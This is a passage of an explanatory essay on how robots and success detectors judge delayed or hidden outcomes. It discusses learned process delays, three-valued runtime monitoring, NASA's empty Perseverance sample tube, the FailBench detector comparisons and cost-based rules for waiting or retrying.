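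The planner can choose to wait, using an action called NoOp ("no operation") that ends as soon as any fact in the robot's description of the world changes. A plan for boiling water might be to put the jug under the faucet, turn the faucet on, wait, turn it off, move the jug to the burner, turn the burner on, and wait again. The planner treats each of these as one step of its search, however long the step takes. It can also fill the time with another job, such as chopping vegetables while the water heats. Because any change ends the wait, the robot has to check which fact changed before it goes on.

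### What the system learned, and how well it planned

The system starts with the robot's skills and one or two demonstrations. It cuts each recorded demonstration wherever a fact changes and sets aside the changes explained by the robot's own actions. It then groups the remaining changes by which fact changed. For each group, it uses a language model to generate a few sets of conditions that might have caused the change, and keeps the set that best combines simplicity with fit to the data. The robot then tries to solve the training tasks, and the system revises its model after each round.

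Liang and colleagues tested this in five simulated tabletop environments. The test tasks generally involved more objects or harder goals than the training tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks the robot solved with the learned model, with a model the researchers wrote by hand, and with only its initial knowledge.

| Environment | What happens by itself | Learned model | Hand-written model | Starting knowledge only |
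|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | A machine fills a jug, and coffee from the jug fills cups | 99.3 | 99.3 | 0 |
| Grow | Plants grow if the watering jug matches the color of the pot | 93.3 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Boil | Water fills a jug, heats up and may spill | 92.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Domino | Falling dominoes topple others | 98.7 | 97.3 | 62.0 |
| Fan | Fans blow a ball through a maze | 97.3 | 97.3 | 0 |

The 62% in Domino is less impressive than it looks because some of those tasks are impossible, and the robot gets credit for recognizing this. Without learning, it classified most tasks as impossible, so it was presumably often right by accident.

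Three existing methods did worse overall. MAPLE, which learns by trial and error which skill to use next, never reached a high success rate, even with about a thousand times as much practice and with tests no harder than its training tasks. ViLA, which prompts a vision-language model for a plan, did well in simple environments such as Coffee when it was given the demonstrations, but did poorly in every environment without them. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may well plan better. VisualPredicator, which learns rules for what each of the robot's actions does, had to treat filling and boiling as different results of NoOp and did not learn that they take different amounts of time.

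The most relevant result for delayed outcomes comes from a variant of the hand-written model that gave every process the same delay. This variant still had the right causes and effects, but its success rate was close to zero. The causes and effects were apparently of little use for planning without roughly correct delays.

All of this concerns short delays that the system could observe. Each attempt lasted at most 300 simulation steps, and the delay distributions also end at 300. The system read the features of objects directly from the simulator, so it always had the information to tell whether the jug was full. It is an open question whether the same approach can learn a delay of hours from a few noisy observations in a real kitchen.

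### True, false and not yet decided

Once a criterion exists, a monitor can apply it while the action's effects unfold. In runtime verification, a branch of computer science, a monitor is a program that checks a running system against a formal rule. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) defines three possible verdicts. The monitor returns "true" if the rule holds in every course of events compatible with the observations so far, and "false" if the rule fails in every one of them. Otherwise it returns "?", which corresponds to the status "pending". A verdict of true or false is permanent, because later observations can only narrow down the possibilities.

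Suppose the rule "the dishes are clean within 150 minutes" means that they are clean at some point in that period. If the dishes were clean at minute 125, the monitor may return "true" as soon as it has established this. If a child then puts a dirty spoon in the machine at minute 140, the result is still "true".

A monitor may return "false" only when nothing that could still happen would satisfy the rule. Usually this means waiting until the deadline, but a monitor with a model of the machine can sometimes return "false" sooner. For example, if the deadline is minute 150, a 120-minute program that hasn't started by minute 31 cannot finish in time.

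Until then, the verdict is "?". It can remain "?" after minute 150 if nobody has looked inside, because the passing of time doesn't show whether the plates are clean. Suppose the robot opens the door at minute 170. If it finds food stuck to the plates, the verdict is "false", provided nobody has used them in the meantime. If it finds them clean, it still can't tell whether they were clean by minute 150, unless the machine recorded when the cycle ended. For hidden effects, it therefore helps to schedule an inspection close to the deadline.

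Some rules rule out one of the verdicts altogether:

| Rule | Can the verdict be "true"? | Can the verdict be "false"? |
|---|---|---|
| The dishes are clean within 150 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| The dishes are clean eventually | Yes | No |
| The floor under the cabinet stays dry forever | No | Yes |
| The floor under the cabinet stays dry for a week | Yes, after a week | Yes |
| Every time the robot starts the machine, the dishes are clean eventually | No | No |

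The rule "the dishes are clean eventually" can never be refuted, because the dishes might still become clean however long the owner has waited, so a robot with this criterion never has to admit failure. The last rule in the table can be neither refuted nor confirmed, because each late wash may still finish and each success may be followed by a failure. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) gives a rule of this form as an example of how often the three-valued scheme ends in "?". A time limit for each wash would at least let the monitor detect a failure.

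A deadline only works if passing it triggers a check. Bollig points out that a monitor that reacts only to incoming events cannot use their absence as evidence. If the dishwasher is supposed to send a message at the end of its cycle but breaks down halfway, no message comes and the monitor stays at "?" indefinitely. A time-out fixes this by triggering the monitor at minute 150 whether or not it has received anything. ExoPredicator's NoOp would also need a time-out on a real robot, since a wait that ends only when something changes might never end.

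*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes one way researchers have split "?", into "presumably true" and "presumably false". In this scheme, a monitor gives "presumably false" when a rule requires something that hasn't happened yet. This works poorly for delayed effects, because one minute into a normal wash the verdict on the dishes would be "presumably false", and a robot that acted on it might press the button again.

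A more useful addition is a verdict for questions that can't be settled. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives a monitor with incomplete information a separate verdict for cases that no further observation would resolve. If someone puts the plates away among others before the robot has looked at them, the robot will probably never find out whether the wash worked. Recording this is more honest than leaving the wash "pending" indefinitely, and the overseer then knows there is no point in waiting.

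### Choosing the evidence: an empty tube on Mars

The hardest part of a criterion is often the evidence. Bollig's formal treatment of fault detection suggests a way to test it. Let $e$ stand for an error that the observer $a$ cannot see directly. The observer can be sure of detecting every error within a time $D$ if

$$\mathsf{G}\bigl(e \to \mathsf{F}_{[0,D]}\,\mathsf{K}_a\,\mathsf{P}\,e\bigr).$$

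$\mathsf{G}$ means "at all times", $\mathsf{F}_{[0,D]}$ "at some point within the next $D$ units of time", $\mathsf{K}_a$ "$a$ knows that", and $\mathsf{P}$ "at some point in the past". In words, whenever an error occurs, the observer knows within time $D$ that one has occurred, so $D$ is an upper limit on the reporting delay. Bollig shows that the condition fails exactly when two possible runs, one with an error and one without, look the same to the observer throughout that time.

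When choosing evidence, it is worth asking whether a failed run could produce the same readings as a successful one. NASA's first attempt to collect a rock sample with the Perseverance rover, in August 2021, shows why.

The rover was supposed to drill a core from a rock, collect it in a tube, and seal and store the tube. The team sent the commands on the evening of August 5. According to NASA's *Assessing Perseverance's First Sample Attempt*, the team met online at 2 a.m. to see the first data. The drill had reached its full commanded depth of 7 centimeters, and a photograph showed the hole with a ring of cuttings around it. About six hours later, further data and an image confirmed that the rover had moved the tube inside, sealed it and stored it. The team was elated, but the volume measurement and another image then showed that the tube was empty.

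The drill depth and the sealing and storage of the tube were execution signals. The photograph of the hole showed a change in the world, but the intended change was a piece of rock in the tube. Only the volume measurement and the image of the inside of the tube were outcome signals.

The execution signals were all correct, and they would have looked the same if the tube had been full. NASA compared the drill's data with those from more than 100 cores drilled in test rocks on Earth and found nothing unusual. In those tests, the tube had always contained at least some rock, according to project manager Jennifer Trosper in *NASA's first Mars sample appears to have crumbled to bits* (Wei-Haas, 2021). An engineer could reasonably have concluded that a full-depth hole meant a sample. But the Martian rock broke into powder and small fragments, which the tube did not retain, and none of the test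 rocks had behaved quite like that.

The volume probe could distinguish success from failure because the two gave very different readings. NASA JPL's *The Extraordinary Sample-Gathering System of NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover* (2020), published before the launch, compares the probe to a ramrod that pushes down into the sample to gauge its size. In an empty tube, the probe meets no resistance where the rock should be. When the rover tried a different rock in September 2021, the cores measured 5.9 and 6.1 centimeters against a target of 6.6, according to Rev's (2021) briefing transcript.

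The design included the check because the team needed to know how much rock was in each tube before the rover sealed it. Later missions were supposed to carry the tubes to Earth, and without a measurement an empty one could have arrived there before anyone noticed. The probe also pushed the rock away from the mouth of the tube to make room for the seal.

The rover nevertheless sealed the empty tube. The probe had made its measurement beforehand, but the sequence ran without human involvement, and the rover recorded the result for the engineers to see afterwards without using it to decide whether to continue. For the following attempt, NASA's *The Next Steps for Sampling on Perseverance* describes a pause after drilling, in which people on Earth would look at images of the tube and confirm that it held a sample before the rover processed it, a step that was hard to undo. The team also planned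 to check the starting conditions before drilling by grinding away a patch of the rock's surface and examining it to judge whether the rock was likely to hold together.

The effect was hidden rather than slow. The rock had crumbled by the time the drilling ended, and most of the team's wait was reporting delay. A slow effect may offer no good moment for such a pause. For the culture that grows overnight in a sealed tube, looking inside before sealing shows only what went in. The evidence would have to come from a method that works on a closed tube, such as a camera that looks through a transparent wall.

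### Where a written criterion falls short

Setting a deadline requires some idea of how long the effect takes. ExoPredicator gets this from examples, but a robot facing an unfamiliar appliance has none. Some delays also have no upper limit. Bollig gives an example of a system in which every error eventually shows but, for any fixed waiting time, some errors take longer. A weak hose connection may be like this, holding for a day or a year.

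In such cases, the overseer can still set a deadline, but it marks when to stop waiting and is little guide to how the hose behaves. The user's needs are often a sensible basis for the deadline. If the owner needs the plates for dinner at seven, a wash that ends at eight has failed, even if the machine normally takes that long.

A precise criterion can also miss what the user wanted. The Boil environment avoids this problem because the simulator provides the goal as a fact called "HumanHappy". The robot learned that this fact becomes true shortly after the jug is full and hot, the faucet and burner are off, the robot's hand is empty and nothing is spilling. In a real kitchen, no such fact is available, so somebody has to guess the list of conditions and then ask whether it is complete.

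It is easy to leave an item out, as happened in the same environment. Water can spill there because no jug is under the faucet or because the jug is already full, but the system learned only the first cause. This is partly because its design allows only one self-running process for each effect, so it would have had to invent a single condition that combined both causes. The hand-written model contained such a condition and solved every task. The learned strength and delay for spilling also stayed almost exactly at their starting values, which suggests that the robot had seen few spills or none. A robot that learns from successful demonstrations will tend to have this gap, because those demonstrations rarely include spills.

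Finally, a criterion doesn't help if no available evidence can show whether it was met. In another of Bollig's examples, runs with and without an error produce the same observations forever, so neither waiting longer nor reasoning better will reveal the error. Suppose the owner wants plates that are free of harmful bacteria. A plate looks the same on camera with or without them. The robot could use the water temperature as indirect evidence, the owner could pay for a laboratory test, or they could agree on a criterion that can be checked by camera and accept that it covers less than the owner hoped for. It is better for the owner to choose before the wash than to assume afterwards that "clean" meant free of harmful bacteria.

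## Judging success right after the action

After a robot stops moving, a person or a program has to compare the evidence with the success criterion. A person can do this for a handful of attempts, but a robot-learning experiment can produce thousands, and few owners want to check every task their robot does. An automated success detector therefore usually makes the first judgment. Robots use its judgments to decide whether to try again, and developers use them to compare robots, filter data and reward robots in training.

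### How detectors reach a verdict

Most detectors judge success by answering a question about images or video. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova et al., 2023) introduced this approach as SuccessVQA, in which a vision-language model is shown a short video and asked, for example, whether the robot has inserted a gear. A developer can now do this without extra training by giving a general-purpose model the instruction and a video or some still frames, and asking for a yes-or-no answer.

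Other developers train a model specifically as a judge. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, used 52,598 records of robot attempts for this. The resulting model, RoboJev, receives the instruction, ten frames spread evenly over the attempt, and the last frame from any other camera. It gives no explanation. The software reads the model's scores for the answers "true" and "false", $z_1$ and $z_0$, and converts them into a probability of success:

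$$p = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T}}$$

(This leaves out two very small corrections.) Chen chose the number $T$, here 0.9, to make the probabilities match the success rates on separate data. Ideally, about 90 of every 100 attempts given a probability of 0.9 succeed. A verdict takes about a quarter of a second on one data-center processor.

Guardian, a detector by Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), compares images from before and after a step and writes out its reasoning before judging whether the step succeeded. Reasoning first takes 4.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 seconds for a version trained to answer directly, and raises accuracy on completed steps from 80% to 83%.

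Some detectors check for failure while the robot is still working. SAFE, for instance, predicts whether a run will fail from the internal states of the policy, the model that turns images into movements. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes certain movements. At each step, Foresight takes the latest images and the policy's next planned movements and predicts a compressed description of the resulting scene. A second network turns the sequence of predictions into a failure score, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs, which limits false alarms as long as later runs resemble those.

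The sequence matters because the same picture can mean different things at different points in a task. A cube lying on the table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after the robot tries to lift it, and correct after the robot puts it down. A version of Foresight that judged each moment separately did little better than chance on real robots.

The usual measure for these detectors is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector judges correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. Foresight scored 0.94 on simulated tasks that took about 250 steps, 0.80 at about 1,500 steps and 0.78 at about 8,600. The longer tasks also differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole decline. Zhang and colleagues reported scores at the alarm setting that worked best for each benchmark, which probably raises them a little.

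Foresight doesn't always transfer between policies. It scored 0.82 when trained on runs of a policy that often recovered from its mistakes and tested on a simpler policy, but 0.52 when the two policies were swapped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a monitor trained without examples of recovery may classify a recovery as a failure.

### FailBench: thirteen detectors on fourteen sources

Developers often test a detector on data from the same source as its training data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) examines how well detectors work on data from other sources. It contains 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes, recorded in fourteen public datasets, twelve with real robots and two simulated. Three quarters of the failures were unintentional. The researchers kept the original labels, but inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any whose labels were wrong or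 ambiguous.

The comparison covered six general-purpose vision-language models, two general robotics models, and five purpose-built failure detectors. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mean balanced accuracy, at 0.77, followed by the open model Gemma 4 31B at 0.75. All five failure detectors scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Each also scored lower than the model its developers started from, although the difference was negligible for two.

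The scores varied greatly between sources:

| What the robots were doing | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Mean of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks with staged mistakes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Picking, placing and pushing | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Fifteen kinds of manipulation skill | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
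| Assembling parts on a task board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

No detector scored above 0.60 on assembly, where success depends on close contact between parts. In a picture of the whole workspace, a peg fully in its hole and one stopped just short differ by a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues examined errors without counting the cases of each type, and concluded that detectors mostly detect when a robot handles the wrong object but mostly miss when the gripper closes on nothing or an object slips. Guardian had a similar pattern in its own tests, catching 96% of failures in which nothing had changed but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong position or state.

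When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but Gemma wrote in its reasoning that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma ended its reasoning on a failed stacking attempt with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, one camera appeared to show grapes in the gripper, while two others showed them on the table, and Gemma again answered "success".

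The evidence for this tendency is informal, because Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of only one model and followed no fixed procedure. The tendency is also not universal, since two of the purpose-built detectors labeled almost everything a failure.

Longer reasoning did not seem to help. Gemma wrote 1,868 characters on average before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one. Too little reasoning is therefore unlikely to have caused the errors, but reasoning may still be useful, since harder cases would tend to produce both more text and more mistakes. Guardian's gain of three points is some evidence that reasoning can help a little. But when Pacaud and colleagues had a person examine Guardian's errors on three test sets, between 68% and 93% began with a wrong description of the images, which later reasoning is unlikely to correct.

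Cropping the images helped somewhat. One model received four frames and drew a rectangle around the region that should show whether the attempt had succeeded, and the detector then judged the attempt from that region. With Gemini in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On assembly, even the best variant of this method reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.65.

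### Why other tests give higher scores

Chen reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for RoboJev, which looks far better than anything in FailBench. That figure comes from 268 attempts with the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm that also appeared in RoboJev's training data. Chen tested the same model on 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups that were not in its robot training data, and ran several general models on both sets:

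| Model | SO-101 | Other laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model RoboJev started from | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Training on the SO-101 helped RoboJev only with that robot. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because the GPT and Claude models had no special training for the SO-101 and their scores fell too, by 14 to 18 points. The second set must therefore be harder. The GPT and Claude models also saw only four frames per attempt, so comparing them directly with RoboJev is not quite fair. The newer models in the table score about the same on varied data as the leader in FailBench, which tested older models, and this suggests that newer models have not solved the problem.

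Even the choice of attempts from a single collection can affect scores. Chen's SO-101 recordings come from a collection that FailBench also uses, and the best FailBench detector scored only 0.78 on it. The newer models may explain part of the gap. But FailBench included only attempts by the most successful policy in the collection, and a competent robot's mistakes may be harder to spot.

The difference between tests is even clearer for Guardian. Pacaud and colleagues trained it on about 36,000 examples, many of them failures created by altering successful attempts. For real recordings, they often kept the images and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot picking up a spoon became a failed attempt to pick up a fork. On their test sets, Guardian recognized 91% of successfully completed steps and 76% of failed ones. In FailBench, it averaged 0.63. Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85 on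 two of its own test sets that were included in FailBench, close to the published results, so the testing procedure does not explain the low average. On the other eleven sources that contained both successes and failures, it averaged 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the model that Pacaud and colleagues had started from.

An uneven mix of successes and failures can also make a poor detector look good. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 80%. In FailBench, RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" to all 30 failures from the same source and to 28 of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

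Most scores also leave out unclear cases, which a robot working in a kitchen would still have to judge. Chen collected 200 videos that hobbyists and others had shared publicly, and a human judge could not tell from 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev labelled 93.3% of the other 135 correctly, but that score doesn't cover the 65 that Chen left out. FailBench excludes attempts that its sources labelled as borderline.

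Finally, the labels can be wrong, even in simulation. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, examined the programs that decide success in three popular simulated benchmarks. They found 61 defects in 49 of 142 tasks, and 40 of the defects let the robot pass without doing what the instruction asked. In one task, the robot had to place an object on a stand. The program checked that the object was roughly above the stand and that the robot had sent the command to open the gripper. Like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, it registered that a command had been sent without checking that the command had been carried out. The program therefore recorded a success while the gripper still held a computer mouse 21 centimeters above the stand.

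Song and colleagues repaired the programs and rescored existing policies. This changed up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts but not the ranking of the policies. Results on some individual tasks changed far more. One policy's success rate at pressing a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because its gripper had usually stopped above the bell without touching it.

### How far to trust a verdict

The share of "success" verdicts that are wrong depends partly on how often the robot succeeds, so a balanced accuracy of 0.77 does not mean that 23% of those verdicts are wrong.

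Here is an illustrative example with made-up numbers. A detector recognizes 85% of successes and 69% of failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and the robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the verdicts would be as follows:

| | Detector answers "success" | Detector answers "failure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Robot failed | 62 | 138 | 200 |
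| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Of the 742 "success" verdicts, 62 are wrong, or about 8%. In general, if the robot succeeds with probability $p$ and the detector recognizes a share $a$ of successes and a share $b$ of failures, then

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{verdict "success"}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-b)}{pa + (1-p)(1-b)}.$$

An error rate of 8% improves on the 20% an overseer would get by assuming that every attempt had worked. But errors add up over a long task. If they are independent, the chance that ten "success" verdicts in a row are all correct is $(680/742)^{10}$, or about 42%.

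The "failure" verdicts are much less reliable, since 120 of the 258 are wrong. If a robot tries again after each of them, almost half of its retries will repeat an action that had already worked.

The same detector's "success" verdicts are less reliable when the robot fails more often. If the robot succeeds only half the time, about 27% of them are wrong. On assembly tasks, a detector may add very little. One that recognizes 60% of successes and 60% of failures would match the best FailBench score for assembly. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, 14% of that detector's "success" verdicts would be wrong, compared with 20% if every attempt were assumed successful.

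Combining detectors helps less than one might expect. Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of the three strongest detectors and got a balanced accuracy of 0.78, against 0.76 for the best detector alone. The vote should have scored about 0.83 if the three had made independent errors and had been equally good at recognizing successes and failures. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

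An overseer could accept only the verdicts to which RoboJev assigns a high probability, but would first need to check some attempts by hand in the place where the robot works, because the accuracy of these probabilities varies between robots. On the SO-101, they differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. On other robots the gap was about 15 points, and the probabilities were often too low.

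### What a wrong verdict does to the task

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the robot does next. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues tested this by adding errors on purpose in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026). In their system, the planner, a vision-language model, gives a short command such as "put the banana in the bowl", and a separate policy carries it out. A success detector repeatedly checks whether the robot has completed the command, and the planner chooses the next one after a positive verdict.

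The researchers made the detector as accurate as they could by giving it information from the simulator, such as which objects were touching. They then added random errors to its answers at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, testing false "success" and false "failure" verdicts separately. At 10%, the errors did not hurt performance, which even rose slightly. At higher rates, false "success" verdicts hurt performance badly, while false "failure" verdicts had only a moderate effect.

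Hu and colleagues think this is because a false "success" makes the planner move on before the robot has finished. Repeated checking probably makes the difference larger. A single false "success" ends a command, and at an error rate of 30%, the chance of getting at least one over three checks is 66%. A false "failure" only delays the end until the next check, and even at an error rate of 50%, three in a row happen only one time in eight.

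That calculation works only if the errors are independent, as they were by design in this experiment. Hu and colleagues warn that a real detector may make the same mistake many times in a row. If the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the bowl, the detector may miss a success at every check, and the command may keep running for a very long time. False "failure" verdicts could therefore do much more harm on a real robot than they did here.

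The result for 10% may depend on the planner seeing new images before each command, which often lets it notice that the banana is still on the table and send the robot back. It couldn't do this with a hidden failure, such as a plug that didn't quite connect. The experiment also used simulated tabletop tasks with a two-minute limit, so it can't show how errors build up over hours.

Pacaud and colleagues tested different checkers on a real robot arm, running three tasks 20 times each with every setup. The robot could retry up to three times after a "failure" verdict. It completed 34 of the 60 runs without a checker, 28 with a general model that had no training on robot failures, and 44 with Guardian. When a person moved or swapped objects during the run, it completed 9 without a checker, 25 with the general model and 38 with Guardian. A poor checker can apparently lower the success rate when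 the robot is working well, but raise it when things often go wrong. Both models also checked the robot's plans, so not all of the difference comes from judging results.

### Getting better evidence

If most errors come from misreading images, a robot may do better to collect other evidence than to ask the same question again. Insertion is especially hard to judge from camera images. *Symmetry-Aware Fusion of Vision and Tactile Sensing via Bilateral Force Priors*, a 2026 paper on robot insertion, gives three reasons: depth is difficult to estimate from an image, the gripper or the part blocks the view, and images don't record contact forces.

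Several studies have added a sensor or camera and measured the result. *ContactDP* (2026) describes experiments in which a robot plugs in electrical connectors, and *LuxTac* (2026) describes a touch sensor for robot grippers. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) reports a test of a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Added evidence | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
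| Several camera views instead of one (Pacaud and colleagues) | Correct verdicts on completed steps | 72% | 83% |
| Wrist camera (*Towards Agentic Robots*) | Tasks completed | 30% | 65% |
| Force sensor, connectors (*ContactDP*) | Insertions completed | 40–70% | 87–93% |
| Force and touch sensors, connectors (*ContactDP*) | Insertions completed | 40–70% | 96–100% |
| Touch sensor, peg in a hole (*LuxTac*) | Insertions completed | 6 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
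| Touch sensor, smooth and dotted cubes (*LuxTac*) | Cubes sorted correctly | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Only the first row measures how well a detector judges an attempt, while the others measure how well a robot performs one. The same sensors would probably improve the detector's verdicts, because a robot that corrects a misaligned plug must be picking up some sign that the plug is not in. *DA-GRD* (2026) also mentions earlier work that used touch to predict whether a grasp would succeed. But a direct test is missing. Four of FailBench's sources recorded forces or sound, but the detectors received only the images.

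Touch has its own limits. The *LuxTac* sensor hardly helped with sorting, probably because its sensing points are more than 4 millimeters apart and the dots on the cubes may be smaller. Touch also can't show whether the robot has chosen the right hole. In the insertion task of *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026), an attempt therefore counts as a success only if the robot went to the correct side of the table and the peg went into a hole. The system checks the location visually and the contact by touch.

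A robot could use weight to check some outcomes that a camera can't see. For example, a robot with a force sensor in its wrist could lift an opaque jug to tell whether it is full. None of these studies tested weight as evidence of success, but it would probably be useful for tasks like filling and pouring.

Extra cameras are useful mainly if the detector can combine their views. Guardian's accuracy rose to 83% when it received each view as a separate image, but only to 74% when Pacaud and colleagues joined the views into one large picture. A model may also fail to use evidence it already has, as the grapes in FailBench show.

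A robot can also move to get a better view. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), the robot asks a vision-language model the same question, such as whether the cup is on the table, in several wordings. If the answers disagree, the robot treats the result as uncertain. If they agree, it checks whether the current view is good enough to tell, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If the view is not good enough, the model outputs a direction, and the robot moves and repeats the process until the view is good enough or it reaches its viewpoint limit.

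Sometimes no viewpoint shows enough to judge whether an action succeeded. *ActiveArena* (2026) distinguishes "focus", where the robot moves a camera or an object to see a detail better, from "interact", where it handles containers or obstacles to reveal what they hide, such as by opening a dishwasher. Handling things can disturb them, so it makes sense to try moving a camera first.

### Effects that have not happened yet

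All of these methods determine more accurately what state the world is in at the time of the check. One minute after the robot presses the start button on a dishwasher, even a perfect detector with a camera inside the machine would still detect dirty plates.

A yes/no judge cannot answer "pending". Suppose a robot asked to "wash the dishes" has just pressed the dishwasher's start button. Chen's instructions for RoboJev count an unfinished attempt as a failure, so the correct answer under those rules is "failure", although nothing has gone wrong. A detector that is biased towards "success" might accept the button press as enough. The detector used by Hu and colleagues can answer "uncertain", but that could mean either that the camera has a bad view or that the effect has not happened yet.

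Song and colleagues' repaired programs count a success only after the conditions have held for one second. This catches a stack of blocks that is already toppling when the robot lets go. For the dishwasher's hose, the conditions would have to hold for days or weeks.

Monitors such as Foresight estimate an outcome before it happens, but they are trained on runs whose outcome was known when the recording ended. A developer could perhaps train one to predict whether plates will come out clean from the sound of the first few minutes of a dishwasher cycle, using labels that someone added after each cycle. Its output would still be a forecast and could not confirm that a particular load had come out clean.

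## Telling a late effect from a failed action while waiting

While a robot waits for an outcome, often its only evidence is that nothing has happened yet. This is weak evidence of failure at first and becomes stronger as time passes. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) describes the same problem in online advertising, where a "conversion" might be a purchase that follows a click. Until the purchase appears, the advertiser can't tell whether it is still to come or will never happen.

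The robot can still estimate how likely each possibility is. Let $q$ be the probability, before any evidence comes in, that the action fails. Let $F(t)$ be the share of successful runs that have shown their effect by time $t$. If nothing has shown by then, the probability that the action failed is

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{nothing by } t) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-F(t))}.$$

For example, out of 1,000 runs with $q = 0.1$, 100 fail and never show an effect. By the time half of the 900 successful runs have shown an effect, the other 450 still look just like the failures. So 100 of the 550 runs without an effect, or 18%, are failures.

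| Successful runs that have shown their effect, $F(t)$ | Successful runs still without one | Failed runs | Probability of failure | Time for the jug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% | Step 33 |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% | Step 42 |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% | Step 49 |

The last column uses a bell curve for the jug-filling delays that ExoPredicator learned. Failure goes from unlikely to almost certain in 16 steps. Before about step 17, the probability of failure stays close to 10%, because hardly any successful run would have finished by then.

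The delays don't have to follow a bell curve. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) uses the same term, $1 - F(t)$, for the chance that a conversion comes later, without assuming a fixed shape for the distribution of delays. This would suit a dishwasher with a quick program and a long one, because its finishing times form two clusters.

Medical statisticians use the same calculation. Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models*, divide patients into those who will never have a relapse and those who may. The longer a patient goes without a relapse, the more likely they are to be in the first group, which is the good outcome for the patient.

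### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a successful action always shows its effect eventually, that a failed action never seems to have produced it, and that the sensors detect the effect as soon as it arrives. If a detector recognizes only a share $a$ of the effects that have arrived, one look without a sign of success is weaker evidence of failure, and $1 - F(t)$ becomes $1 - aF(t)$. With $a = 0.85$ and $F(t) = 0.99$, the probability of failure is 41% instead of 92%. For a hidden effect, $a$ is zero, and the probability stays at $q$ however long the robot waits.

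The estimates must also fit the case at hand. A dishwasher connected to a cold water supply may take longer than the machines from which a developer estimated $F$, and the robot would then give up on washes that would have succeeded. Stopping the recordings too early also distorts the estimates. If a developer stops after an hour and counts every run that hasn't succeeded by then as a failure, a success that takes two hours is miscounted, which makes $q$ too high and makes successful runs look faster than they are. Cipriani and colleagues' method avoids this by treating a patient who hasn't relapsed by the end of the study as undecided and estimating the probability that the patient belongs to each group.

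Finally, the formula only takes into account that the effect has not yet appeared. A robot that also hears the dishwasher's pump should lower its estimate of the probability that the action failed.

### Choosing between waiting, checking and trying again

A probability of failure doesn't determine what the robot should do, because the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. Let $R$ be the cost of a needless retry, $M$ the cost of leaving a failed action uncorrected, and $p$ the probability that the action failed. If the robot has to decide now, retrying has the lower expected cost when

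$$p > \frac{R}{R+M}.$$

Suppose a robot has switched on a kettle for guests and can switch on a second one in case the first has failed. Switching on the second kettle needlessly wastes some electricity, while missing a failure leaves the guests without tea. If missing a failure is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. With $q = 0.1$, the robot should switch on the second kettle once the water would have boiled in about 56% of successful runs. If a needless retry were instead 19 times as bad as a missed failure, the threshold would be 95%, and the robot should wait until about 99.4% of successful runs would have shown their effect.

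The robot can usually wait another minute before deciding whether to retry, which delays a retry by only that minute. This favors waiting, especially while $F(t)$ is rising quickly and the next minute is likely to provide new evidence.

A second look with the same camera helps mainly if a successful action would be more likely to show its effect by then. Better evidence is harder to get, and its value is limited. By the rule above, even a perfect check can reduce the expected loss by at most the smaller of $pM$ and $(1-p)R$, which is the expected loss of the best choice without it. In the kettle example, with $R = 1$, $M = 4$ and $p = 0.53$, this limit is about 0.47, or half the loss from a needless retry. The most useful evidence is often whether the process is under way. A kettle that is warm after a minute is probably slow, while one that is still cold may never have started.

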